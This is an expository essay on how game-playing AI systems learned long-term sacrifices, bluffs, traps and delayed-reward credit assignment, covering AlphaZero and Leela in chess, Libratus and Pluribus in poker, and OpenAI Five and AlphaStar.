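Stockfish often failed to detect the danger during the games. *AlphaZero vs the Drawn Evaluation*, a Chess.com article, discusses a game in which AlphaZero gave up several pawns to open lines. On move 38 Stockfish evaluated the position at 0.2 pawns, practically a draw, but five moves later Stockfish was lost. A Lichess study describes the same pattern in another 2018 win. AlphaZero played a well-known gambit and then offered two more pawns, and Stockfish detected the strength of the attack too late to avoid giving up a piece.

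Later engines do not rate all of AlphaZero's moves highly. In one opening, AlphaZero left a knight where a pawn could take it and made a quiet pawn move, a4, so that a rook could swing across the board. In *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*, Sadler calls the plan exceptionally strong but says that none of his engines rated the pawn move highly. TCEC is the Top Chess Engine Championship, the main competition for chess programs.

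Having strong engines play a position from both sides is a tougher test. Season 20 of the championship did this with a line from *Game Changer*'s analysis of an AlphaZero game, in which White gives up a rook and two pawns for a knight within twelve moves. *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal* records that White won both games, so Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero each won as White and lost as Black. Two games are a small sample, and AlphaZero never played this exact line, but White's compensation was sufficient against the best defence available at the time.

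### Whether AlphaZero plans ahead

In DeepMind's announcement (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*), Sadler credits AlphaZero with a "very human sense of consistent purpose". A sacrifice whose benefit appears 17 or 22 moves later looks like the first step of a plan, but AlphaZero could arrive at it in two ways.

One way AlphaZero can plan ahead is through search. At 60,000 positions a second, it examines more than ten million positions in three minutes, concentrating on a few lines of play, some of them long. Each line is a plan in a straightforward sense, since it lists what AlphaZero would do next and how the opponent might respond.

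The other is the value output. In "Endgame class", the network could have learned from millions of finished games that a king shut in behind enemy pawns tends to lose. It would then rate the position after the pawn sacrifice highly without calculating a line in which a rook captures on a2 on move 50. On each later move, AlphaZero would search again and choose whatever kept the king shut in. The sequence would look purposeful because the same evaluation guided each choice.

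The second explanation is more plausible for AlphaZero than for a person, because its network receives the recent board positions but no record of why earlier moves were played. AlphaZero can also make long-term sacrifices from positions it did not choose. Sadler files a 2018 win with Black under the title "Long-term sacrifice". McGourty describes a cascade of sacrifices in that game and notes that the opening, the Leningrad Dutch, was imposed on AlphaZero. AlphaZero could not have planned the sacrifices from the first move, but it could have planned them once the set opening was over.

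Both mechanisms probably contribute, with search working out the next several moves and the value output estimating how the game will go after that. Either could produce the same moves, so the games alone aren't enough to tell them apart. Researchers have had to examine the networks themselves, and have found signs of look-ahead inside Leela's even when it plays without search.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

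Players began to borrow ideas from AlphaZero soon after DeepMind published its games. In 2019 the magazine New In Chess described Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, sacrificing pawns successfully and pushing his h-pawn at the opposing king, as AlphaZero did.

Lisa Schut and colleagues tested such learning more directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They looked for directions in the network's internal activity that separated the continuations AlphaZero's search preferred from inferior ones. They called these directions concepts and kept only those that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of the network improved after training on positions that illustrated it, and new if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones.

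Four top grandmasters then attempted puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles. All four did better the second time. Practice may account for part of the gain, since there were so few players and each was compared only with their own earlier score. The study suggests that AlphaZero's unusual moves follow patterns regular enough for an expert to learn from examples. It doesn't settle the question of planning, because a direction can separate good continuations from bad ones without containing the moves themselves.

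### Leela Chess Zero

DeepMind never released AlphaZero. Volunteers rebuilt it from the published description as Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine usually called Leela or Lc0. Its play soon resembled AlphaZero's in some respects. Pete notes that both programs often place a lone advanced pawn where it cramps the opponent's position, which each seems to have learned to do independently.

Leela often wins slowly. In season 17 of the engine championship, Stockfish and Leela each won with White in the same seven openings. *The TCEC17 Computer Chess Superfinal* gives the average length of those wins as 62 moves for Stockfish and 134 for Leela. Part of the difference is style, since Leela tends to gain space and squeeze its opponent while Stockfish attacks the king. Leela also often delays finishing games it is already winning.

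One of Leela's most extreme sacrifices was an attempt to draw a game it was otherwise likely to lose. In a game posted in the forum thread *Nice queen sacrifice from Lc0*, Leela, as Black, gave up its queen for a knight on move 47. Leela evaluated White as 0.85 pawns ahead after the sacrifice and 8.27 pawns ahead after the main alternative. White couldn't break through with its extra material because the pawns were locked together. Leela never recovered the material, and White still had its queen when the game ended in a draw on move 132.

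Long-term sacrifices are no longer a speciality of programs trained like AlphaZero. Stockfish adopted a small neural network for its evaluation in 2020, and it was still meeting Leela Chess Zero in the championship final in 2025. In *Whole-board play!*, Sadler (2025) wrote that an exchange sacrifice (a rook for a bishop or knight) in that final first reminded him of a game Stockfish had played in 2020, before it adopted the network. Self-play training made such moves more common, but a program with a hand-made evaluation and a deep enough search could also find some.

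The Leela project has since trained networks for games in which Leela gives a human opponent material odds, for example by starting without a knight. Leela has to find compensation for the knight, as it would after a sacrifice, although it didn't choose to give the knight up. An ordinary network learned from games between equally strong players, where a missing knight almost always loses, so it rates nearly every move close to −1 and has little basis for choosing between them. The odds networks instead estimate results against a weaker opponent, since a position that is hopeless against Stockfish can be promising against a person with three minutes on the clock. They favour complicated positions and avoid exchanges that would make the opponent's extra knight easier to use, and they have beaten grandmasters in fast games.

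## Libratus and Pluribus, 2017 to 2019: bluffs, traps and lines across betting rounds

The value of a bluff, unlike that of a chess sacrifice, depends on how often the player makes it. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built two programs, Libratus and Pluribus, that used self-play to work out how often to bluff. Both beat leading professionals at Texas hold'em. That game has far too many situations to check by hand, but poker with a three-card deck also contains bluffs and traps, and simple arithmetic is enough to work out what each one costs.

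### What a bluff and a trap cost in Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn analysed this game in 1950. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put in one chip, the ante, and take one card. The first player can bet one more chip or check (decline to bet). If the first player bets, the second can call by matching the chip, or fold and lose the ante. If the first player checks, the second can also check, and the higher card wins. If the second player bets instead, the first must call or fold.

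*The Curvature Shadow* (2026) sets out a family of equilibrium strategies for the first player, one for each value of α between 0 and 1/3. The first player bets a jack with probability α and a king with probability 3α, and always checks a queen. If the first player checks and the second bets, the first calls with a king, folds a jack, and calls with a queen with probability 1/3 + α.

The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. With a king, they always bet or call. With a queen, they never bet, and they call a bet a third of the time. With a jack, they fold to a bet, but bluff a third of the time after a check.

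Betting the jack is a bluff and checking the king is a trap, as *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) also classifies them. This is what each choice earns the first player, in chips, against the second player's equilibrium strategy:

| First player's choice | Against the lower remaining card | Against the higher remaining card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, bet | +1 | +4/3 | +7/6 |
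| King, check (trap) | +4/3 | +1 | +7/6 |
| Jack, bet (bluff) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Jack, check | −1 | −1 | −1 |

If the first player bets the king, an opponent with the queen calls a third of the time and folds otherwise, so the first player wins two chips or one, an average of 4/3. An opponent with the jack always folds, and the first player wins one. If the first player checks the king, an opponent with the queen also checks, and the first player wins one chip. An opponent with the jack bluffs a third of the time, so the first player wins two chips or one, again an average of 4/3. Compared with betting, the trap therefore wins a third of a chip less against the queen and a third of a chip more against the jack.

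Bluffing with the jack balances in the same way. An opponent with the king calls, and the bluffer loses two chips. An opponent with the queen folds two times in three, so the bluff breaks even. The average result is −1 chip, the same as giving up.

At equilibrium, neither the trap nor the bluff lowers the first player's expected winnings. This holds only while the second player keeps to the equilibrium. If the second player never bluffed, a king checked as a trap would earn 1 chip on average instead of 7/6. If the second player called every bet with a queen, a bluff would lose two chips on average instead of one.

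These frequencies leave the second player nothing to exploit. When holding a queen and facing a bet, the second player must risk one chip to win the three already in the pot, so a call breaks even if it wins one time in four. The first player bets with one jack for every three kings, so the call wins exactly that often.

Trapping also protects the first player's queen. At α = 1/3, the first player always bets with the king, so a check shows that they don't have it, and they must call two bets in three with the queen to discourage the opponent from bluffing. At α = 0, they always check the king and need to call only one bet in three with the queen. They never bluff in this version, but their average loss is still 1/18 of a chip a hand, the same as in the other versions. They lose on average because acting first is a disadvantage.

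### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Libratus and Pluribus found their frequencies with versions of an algorithm called counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. "Regret" here is a running total that measures how much better an action would have done than the program's current strategy. In its basic form, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Both sides start by choosing every action at random.
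2. For one side, the algorithm calculates what each available action would earn against the other side's current strategy. This includes actions that the program did not choose.
3. It subtracts the average value of the current strategy from the value of each action, and adds the difference to that action's regret.
4. In the next round, the program chooses actions in proportion to their regret. An action with negative regret gets probability zero, unless no action has positive regret, in which case the choice is random again.
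5. The two sides swap roles and repeat the process.

The first player's jack in Kuhn poker shows how a bluff emerges. Against a random opponent, who folds half the time even with a king, betting the jack loses 0.5 chips on average. Checking loses 1.25, because the first player also plays randomly and sometimes calls a bet with the jack, the worst card. Relative to the average of the two, −0.875, betting has a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375, so in the second round the first player always bluffs with a jack.

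By then the second player has learned to call with a queen or king, so the bluff loses two chips. Checking loses one, because the first player has learned to fold the jack to a bet. Checking is one chip better than the current strategy. Its regret rises to 0.625 while the regret for betting stays at 0.375, so the first player bluffs 37.5% of the time in the third round.

The frequencies keep shifting as each side responds to the other. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy over all rounds approaches an equilibrium.

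CFR also solves the credit assignment problem for traps. Players win or lose chips only at the end of a hand, and the algorithm passes that result back through every earlier decision. A check with a strong hand in the second betting round gets credit for the bet it induces in the fourth. AlphaZero learns the value of positions from the games it has played, whereas CFR also compares the chosen action with the alternatives at each decision. It can do this because the program plays both sides and can calculate how the opponent would have responded.

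### Libratus

In Texas hold'em, each player has two private cards, and all players share up to five more. Players bet before any shared cards appear, then again after the first three (the flop), the fourth (the turn) and the fifth (the river). In the no-limit version, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, put the number of decision points in the two-player game at 10^161. Libratus handled a game of this size in three stages.

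Before the match, Libratus used CFR to solve a smaller version of the game, with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. On the river, for example, it sorted 2.4 billion card combinations into 1.25 million groups. The result, which Brown and Sandholm call the blueprint, gives a detailed strategy for early rounds and a rough one for later rounds.

Libratus followed the blueprint until the turn, or until little enough of the hand remained. It then calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of the hand, using the exact sizes of the opponent's bets. It couldn't assume that the opponent was following the blueprint, because an opponent could profit by deviating. So it solved a modified game in which the opponent, with each possible holding, could either play on or take that holding's value under the blueprint. The new strategy had to do about as well as the blueprint against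 every holding.

Overnight, Libratus filled gaps in the blueprint by calculating responses to first-round bet sizes that the professionals used often and that were far from any size it had prepared for. The professionals' search for weak spots thus determined which gaps it filled. It mostly did not try to exploit their individual mistakes.

The calculation during play made a large difference. Against Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, the blueprint alone lost by 0.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% margin of error of 1.5. The full method won by 6.3, with a margin of 2.8. (The big blind is the larger of two forced bets that start each hand, and poker players measure win rates with it.)

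In January 2017 Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them individually. Brown and Sandholm give a p-value of 0.0002, which implies a standard error of about 4 big blinds per 100 hands.

The result surprised the professionals even more because they could study the program every evening. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reproduce, Brown recalls that his team gave the players a log of every hand Libratus had held that day.

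### Why very large bets work

According to Brown, people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. A professional with the second-best possible hand might then think for five minutes about whether to call.

A simplified model explains why a balanced strategy would use such overbets. Suppose one bet remains, and the bettor holds either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent's hand beats only the worthless ones. If the pot is P and the bet is b, a balanced bettor bluffs with a share b/(P + 2b) of the betting hands, and the opponent calls with probability P/(P + b). For a pot of $100:

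| Bet | Bluffs among the betting hands | Opponent calls | Average won by an unbeatable hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 25% | 67% | $133 |
| $100 | 33% | 50% | $150 |
| $1,000 | 48% | 9% | $191 |

The first row has the same proportions as Kuhn poker, where the bet is also half the pot. In the last row the opponent usually folds, but the strong hand still earns more on average because it wins so much when the opponent does call. The bettor can also make nearly as many bluffs as bets with a strong hand. The advantage shrinks or disappears if the opponent may hold an unbeatable hand too, so overbets suit only some situations. Good players had associated overbets with bad play, Brown says, but these bets have since become much more common at high stakes.

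### Pluribus and the six-player game

Pluribus, which followed in 2019, plays against five opponents. With that many players, an equilibrium strategy is no longer guaranteed not to lose, and CFR is no longer guaranteed to find one. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong players in practice.

Pluribus also begins with a blueprint from self-play. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report that computing it took eight days on one 64-core server, at an estimated cost of $144. Early in training, Pluribus sometimes limped, which means matching the big blind instead of raising or folding. It gradually stopped doing so except when it held the small blind, the smaller of the two forced bets, which matched what professionals had already concluded.

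With six players, Pluribus can't always calculate to the end of the hand as Libratus did. On the flop, if more than two players remain, its search stops at the turn card or after a second raise. A single value for the position at that point would not work with hidden cards, so the search lets each player choose from four ways of continuing: the blueprint, and versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising.

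The supplement to *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) explains that each leaning version multiplies the probability of one kind of action by five, then rescales all the probabilities to total 100%. A 10% chance of folding, for example, becomes about 36%. Opponents in the search could choose to fold more if Pluribus considered betting only its strong hands, or to call more if it bluffed too much. The search therefore favours a mixture of bluffs and bets with strong hands that does reasonably well against all these responses.

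Pluribus also accounts for what its actions reveal. A player can hold 1,326 combinations of private cards, and Pluribus estimates how likely each would seem to an observer who sees only the betting. It then computes a strategy for all of them before acting on the cards it holds. In Kuhn poker, for example, at α = 1/6, a check lowers the probability that the first player has the king from 33% to 21% for an observer who holds no card. If the first player always bet the king instead of sometimes trapping with it, a check would lower that probability to zero.

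### How strong the evidence is

Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn each day from a pool of 13. In a separate test, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. Facebook AI (2019), which helped develop the program, reports a later test of the same kind with Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best player of this format. The margins below are in the program's favour, in big blinds per 100 hands.

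| Match | Hands | Margin | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against four professionals, one at a time | 120,000 | 14.7 | about 4 (implied) |
| One Pluribus against five professionals | 10,000 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| Five copies against Elias | 5,000 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Five copies against Ferguson | 5,000 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Five copies against Loeliger | 5,000 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The evidence for Libratus is much stronger than the evidence for Pluribus. For the main Pluribus match, Brown and Sandholm reported a one-sided p-value of 0.028. A two-sided 95% interval would run from about −0.1 to 9.7, which just includes zero. Loeliger's result is compatible with equal strength. Together, the matches make it likely that Pluribus was better than most of its opponents, but by an uncertain amount.

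Pluribus lost chips in the main match, but the margin in the table comes from AIVAT, a method that removes part of the luck. When Pluribus picks up two aces, for example, AIVAT subtracts an estimate of what aces are worth and adds the average estimate over all the hands it might have received. These corrections cancel out over many deals even if the estimates are poor, so a bad estimate makes the result noisier without favouring either side. *Playing the Player* (Paterson and Sanders, 2025) misdescribes AIVAT when it objects that the method only measures how closely Pluribus followed a perfect version of its own strategy.

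Their other objection is that players who risk none of their own money may gamble more than they would in a real game. That is plausible for Libratus, whose opponents shared a prize pool. In the Pluribus match, players had less reason to gamble because their pay depended on luck-adjusted results that they did not see until the end.

### Donk bets and mixed strategies

Professionals noticed that Pluribus often bet first in a round after only calling in the previous one. Players call this a donk bet and usually consider it a mistake. *PokerBench* (2025) gives the standard reasons. The player who raised before the flop tends to hold stronger cards, so betting into that player loses money on average. Donk betting also splits a player's hands between betting and checking, and each group then needs its own balance of strong hands and bluffs.

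That bookkeeping is hard for a person but routine for a program that calculates a strategy for every holding. Pluribus made donk bets far more often than the professionals did. Self-play would probably have eliminated the habit if it lost much money, though that doesn't prove each bet was correct.

Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was randomising consistently. He said people try to do the same, but most can't do it in a perfectly random way. Ferguson said it was hard to pin Pluribus down to any kind of hand.

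### One bluff through four betting rounds

*Computers Can Now Bluff Like a Poker Champ. Better, Actually* (Hernandez, 2019) describes a hand in which Pluribus bluffed Loeliger. Each player began with $10,000.

1. Before the flop, Pluribus had the ace and two of clubs and raised to $250. Two players called, making the pot $800. The raise concealed how weak the two was, since Pluribus would also raise with a pair of aces.
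2. The flop was the jack of spades, five of diamonds and king of clubs, which gave Pluribus nothing. It bet $800, as a player with a pair of kings might. One opponent folded and Loeliger called.
3. The turn was the three of hearts. Pluribus could now make a straight with a four, a chance of about 9%. It bet $2,400, again the size of the pot. The bet did not reveal whether it already had a strong hand or still needed a card.
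4. The river was the eight of spades, so Pluribus had only an ace. It bet its last $6,550 into a pot of $7,200. Loeliger had a king and a ten, which gave him a pair of kings, and folded the better hand.

Pluribus won $3,750 of other players' money. Its last bet would break even as a bluff if Loeliger folded about 48% of the time. Loeliger needed to win about 32% of the time to justify a call. His fold wasn't necessarily a mistake, even though he would have won by calling. If Pluribus was bluffing at a balanced rate, calling and folding with a hand like his were worth about the same.

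A simple model shows how such a line can stay balanced over several rounds. Suppose a player bets the size of the pot on the flop, turn and river against one opponent, and new cards never change which hands are strong. For every 27 hands the player bets on the flop, 8 can be strong and 19 weak. The player bets all 8 strong hands again on the turn and river, but only 10 of the weak hands on the turn and 4 on the river. Most bluffs therefore stop before the last bet, and each further bet is better evidence of a strong hand. The ace and two would be among the few weak hands that the player bets on all three rounds.

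Pluribus did not have to plan the whole bluff at the start. Three players saw the flop, so its search there stopped no later than the turn. On the turn it could calculate to the end of the hand, and on the river it calculated again. At each point its strategy might have called for abandoning the bluff some of the time. Pluribus kept track of which hands it would have bet earlier, and this linked the rounds by determining which strong hands its next bet could represent.

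### Traps when more cards are coming

Traps also run across several rounds. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019) shows Pluribus winning a hand with a trap. Trapping carries a risk in Texas hold'em that it lacks in Kuhn poker, because a check can give the opponent another card for free. Suppose betting a strong hand now would win $130 on average, and checking would win $140 if the hand stayed ahead. If the free card gives the opponent the better hand 10% of the time, checking earns at most $126 on average, and any further chips lost would reduce that.

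Trapping therefore makes the most sense when few cards can hurt the strong hand and the opponent is likely to bet after a check. Traps also occur in games with more than two players. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) notes that the known equilibria of three-player Kuhn poker include both bluffs and traps.

Researchers could use the 10,000 released hands to measure how often Pluribus checked with strong cards. Haaf, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Rational AI*, analysed only whether players in those hands folded before the flop, so their figures don't cover traps in later betting rounds.

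### A fixed strategy and no reputation

Haaf and colleagues found that Pluribus seemed to become more cautious after a win or loss. This is hard to reconcile with its design, because Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. The finding more likely reflects differences in the cards and seats, or errors in the statistical model, which had to estimate each hand's chance of winning.

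A person may show a failed bluff in the hope that opponents will call too often in later hands. Pluribus played only for the result of the current hand. Its training scored each hand separately, and stacks were reset to $10,000 before every hand in the match. Opponents could form a view of Pluribus over thousands of hands, but it did not choose its actions to shape that view.

Michael Gagliano, one of the professionals, told Hernandez that Pluribus was "just sitting and waiting" for people to slip. This describes how it felt to play against Pluribus better than what the program did, since it would have played the same strategy against someone who never slipped.

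With this approach, Pluribus may win less from weak players than it could. In Kuhn poker, if the second player always folded a queen, the first could bluff with every jack and lose an average of half a chip with those hands instead of a whole chip. An equilibrium player bluffs with at most a third of its jacks, so it gets only part of that gain.

### Later poker programs

Some later programs give up this protection to win more from weak opponents. Paterson and Sanders's program Patrick keeps a record of its opponents and adjusts to them. It bets weak pairs against players who call too much and raises more against those who fold too much. In early 2023 it played 64,267 hands online and won 3.0 big blinds per 100 hands, give or take about 2, after the site's fees. The average player on the site lost 13. Patrick played at the lowest stakes, so the result doesn't show that it could beat Pluribus's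 opponents.

*AlphaExploitem* (2026) also trains an agent to exploit suboptimal play, and tests it against equilibrium opponents. For Kuhn poker it sets α to 1/3, so the equilibrium opponent always bets the king when acting first and never traps with it. An agent's results against one equilibrium strategy therefore may not show how it would handle the others.

*Preference-CFR* (2024) changes CFR so that a designer can choose a more passive or aggressive style of play. The passive version calls almost every time with some of the worst starting hands, so its opponents find it hard to tell whether it is calling with a weak hand or setting a trap with a strong one.

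Language models have learned poker less reliably. In *PokerBench*'s matches, GPT-4 never raised with weak hands, so an observant opponent could fold whenever it raised. It also made 15 donk bets and won every one of those hands, but its opponent was a fine-tuned Llama model that rarely bet or raised, so the wins are little evidence of whether the bets would work against a more aggressive player.

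The opposite fault appears in *Game Arena* (2026), which had ten language models play two-player Texas hold'em. GPT-5 mini raised with 98.3% of its hands when it acted first and lost 94.9 big blinds per 100 hands, by far the worst result. Yet Grok 4 raised with 95.0% and won 27.1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview raised least often, at 52.8%, and lost 15.2. How often a model raised when acting first did not determine whether it won. *Game Arena* attributes much of the difference between GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 to how well they played the later betting rounds.

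## OpenAI Five, 2018 to 2019: how a distant reward reaches an early move

OpenAI Five is a program that plays the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five players, each controlling one hero, gather gold and try to destroy the main building in the other team's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes around 20,000 decisions in that time, compared with about 80 moves in a chess game and a few decisions in a poker hand. OpenAI trained the program by self-play for ten months. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none, in a version of the game with 17 of the usual 117 heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how training could credit a choice in the fifth minute for something that happened much later.

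### How much a later reward counts

With a discount factor γ, the return from any moment is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward. If every reward were 1 and the game never ended, the sum would be 1/(1 − γ). A discounted, endless future is therefore worth as much as 1/(1 − γ) steps counted in full. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), a theoretical paper on how to define intelligence in machines, calls this number the effective horizon. Berner and colleagues turn it into game time by multiplying it by T, the length of a step:

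H = T/(1 − γ)

OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame of a game that runs at 30 frames a second, so the time per step, T, is 0.133 seconds. Forty-five minutes is about 20,250 steps, and a reward that far away has a weight of γ^20,250, where γ is the discount factor per step.

| γ | Horizon | Weight of a reward 3 minutes away | Weight of a reward 45 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − 1/1,350 (about 0.9993) | 3 minutes | 37% | 3 in 10 million |
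| 1 − 1/6,300 (about 0.9998) | 14 minutes | 81% | 4% |
| 1 − 1/27,000 (about 0.99996) | 1 hour | 95% | 47% |

A reward's weight falls smoothly with its delay, to 37% at one horizon and 5% at three horizons, so rewards beyond the horizon still count. But with a three-minute horizon, a win 45 minutes away has practically no influence on what the program learns about the opening.

γ can also be read as the chance, at each step, that the episode continues, as Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) explain in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. An agent trained with a 14-minute horizon values rewards as if the game had a 1 in 6,300 chance of ending at every step.

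### Learning from two seconds at a time

OpenAI Five's network has a memory that it updates at every step. Training adjusts the network by back-propagation, which calculates how each parameter affected the output. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) point out that the program learned to play games of up to an hour even though training traced these effects back through only 16 steps, or 2.1 seconds.

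Training used rewards from a somewhat longer stretch of play. The machines that played the games sent data for training in segments of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. In an early version, they sent the data only after a whole game had finished, but by then the network had changed so much that the data were often useless or harmful.

Most segments contain no win or loss. Training therefore adds up the rewards in the segment and uses the value function's estimate at the end of the segment in place of the rewards from the rest of the game. Learning one estimate from another is called bootstrapping. The noughts-and-crosses agent that shifted each table entry towards the next one did the same on a small scale.

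An example with four states shows how a reward travels back. The agent moves from A to B to C to D and earns a reward of 1 for leaving D. All the value estimates start at 0, and γ is 0.9. Each training pass sets a state's estimate to the reward for leaving it plus 0.9 times the next state's estimate from the previous pass.

| After pass | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
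| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Each update uses only the next step, yet after four passes the reward has reached A. Suppose the agent could also stop at A and take 0.5 at once. Stopping still looks better after three passes, but worse after four. Until then, the agent has to keep trying the long route occasionally, or it will never learn that the route is better. If each state stood for a 34-second segment, a reward 14 minutes away would need about 25 passes.

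The rule for crediting individual actions works over an even shorter time. It looks at how much the situation improved at each step after the action, measured as

r + γV(next) − V(current)

and reduces the weight of each later improvement by a further factor of 0.95 per step. Most of the weight falls within about 20 steps, or 2.7 seconds. If a hero takes up a position that will win a fight two minutes later, the move earns credit mainly because the value estimate rises within those few seconds. The network has to recognise the position as a good one, much as AlphaZero's network could learn to recognise a shut-in king.

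This makes learning depend on a good value function, since bootstrapping also passes back its errors. Berner and colleagues describe a possible case from a second agent, Rerun, which they trained from scratch with the final version of the code. It got worse when it began using the Divine Rapier, a powerful item that enemies can pick up when its owner dies. They suspect that the item made rewards vary so much that the network couldn't learn reliable values. With the item banned, the agent kept improving.

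### Training with longer horizons

To test whether distant rewards helped, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and resumed its training with several horizons, including the original three minutes for comparison. They used a skilled agent because they didn't expect a beginner to plan far ahead. They measured how often each retrained agent beat the agent they had started from.

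Longer horizons raised the win rate, up to the longest OpenAI tried, which it reported as 6 to 12 minutes. The gains shrank as the horizon grew. OpenAI plotted the win rates but did not give the exact figures.

Berner and colleagues conclude that training could assign credit for rewards 6 to 12 minutes away. The experiment is good evidence that a 3-minute horizon was too short, but weaker evidence for the 6-to-12-minute range. Extending the horizon from 3 to 12 minutes also raises the weight of a reward 4 minutes away from 26% to 72%, so much of the improvement could have come from rewards only slightly beyond the old horizon.

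Rerun's results also suggest that the longest horizons mattered little. OpenAI Five's horizon rose from 1 minute to 14 during training. Rerun's never exceeded 6 minutes, but Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. The two training runs differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

A program trained over a long horizon doesn't necessarily plan that far ahead. Raiman and colleagues trained small additional networks to use OpenAI Five's memory to predict which buildings its team would soon attack. They found evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them.

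These tests would probably have missed much longer plans, because the predictions were discounted with a two-minute horizon. For a building that would fall in five minutes, the target was only 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The tests show that the memory held information about the next minute or so, but not whether it held anything about the next ten minutes.

### Rewards on the way to a win

With a short horizon and a reward only for winning, OpenAI Five would have had almost nothing to learn from early in the game. OpenAI also rewarded events that players generally consider good, a practice known as reward shaping. The team chose the weights of these rewards at the start of the project, using its knowledge of the game, and later made only minor changes.

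| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 |
| Destroying a barracks in the enemy base | 6 |
| Destroying a second-tier tower | 3 |
| Gaining 100 gold | 0.6 |
| The hero's own death | −1 |

Unlike AlphaZero, which received no reward for keeping a pawn, OpenAI Five received rewards for gold. Giving up gold therefore reduced its reward, and later rewards had to outweigh that loss.

Suppose a hero can either collect 300 gold now or help to destroy a second-tier tower in three minutes. Destroying the tower earns a reward of 3, the same as collecting 500 gold. Discounted over the three-minute wait, that reward is worth about 184 gold with a three-minute horizon and about 404 with a 14-minute one, so giving up the 300 gold is the better choice only with the longer horizon.

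This calculation leaves out two adjustments that OpenAI made. One reduces rewards by 40% for each ten minutes of game time, except the reward for winning, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise dominate training. After 45 minutes, destroying a barracks earns 0.6, while a win still earns 5. The other adjustment, called team spirit, sets how much of each hero's reward the team shares. OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1 during training. At 1, the five heroes split every reward equally, so a hero loses nothing by leaving gold for a teammate.

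The designers of OpenAI Five had already decided that towers were valuable, and the shaped rewards reflected that. The system could therefore learn early moves that helped it take a tower without having to connect each one to a win 40 minutes later.

At one stage of OpenAI Five's training, all five heroes tended to stay together in one of the map's three lanes, which earned more in the short term but gave up the resources in the other lanes. OpenAI added a penalty for leaving assigned lanes, although a later test suggested that it may not have been necessary. A team member also found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero produced an agent that beat the original about 55% of the time. The new agent's shaped reward was about the same, which may be why training had not produced the improvement.

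Berner and colleagues also tried a small training run that rewarded only the final result, with a one-hour horizon. The agent reached a skill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program with hand-written rules. On this scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. The agent needed much more data to learn than with shaped rewards. It seemed weak early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end, as one would expect if credit spreads back from the result. Shaping was therefore not essential for learning to win, at least against weak opponents, but the run was too small to show whether an agent trained this way could have reached championship level.

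### Reward timing in AlphaZero, AlphaStar and DeepNash

| System | Main reward | Discount in training | Use of the final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five | Winning and intermediate events | Horizon of 1 to 14 minutes | Mostly through value estimates |
| AlphaZero | Final result | None | Direct target for every position |
| AlphaStar | Final result, with guidance from human games | Not given in the paper's main text | Partly through value estimates |
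| DeepNash | Final result, with an adjustment at each move | None | Training on complete games |

AlphaZero did not need bootstrapping because its games were short enough to finish before training on them. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), its successor MuZero also learned from the final outcome in board games, but used a value estimate after ten steps in Atari video games. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), which follows the same design, sets the discount factor γ to 0.997 for Atari. At 15 actions a second, that gives a horizon of about 22 seconds.

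AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, plays games of about ten minutes with thousands of actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues trained it to maximise its win rate. They also rewarded it for following strategies sampled from human games and penalised it for departing from a policy trained on those games. A human build order can guide an agent through thousands of steps that random exploration would almost never get right.

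During training, AlphaStar's value function received information about the opponent that the policy did not. This made its estimates less noisy and credit easier to assign. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained with this extra information won 82% of games on average, compared with 22% for agents trained without it.

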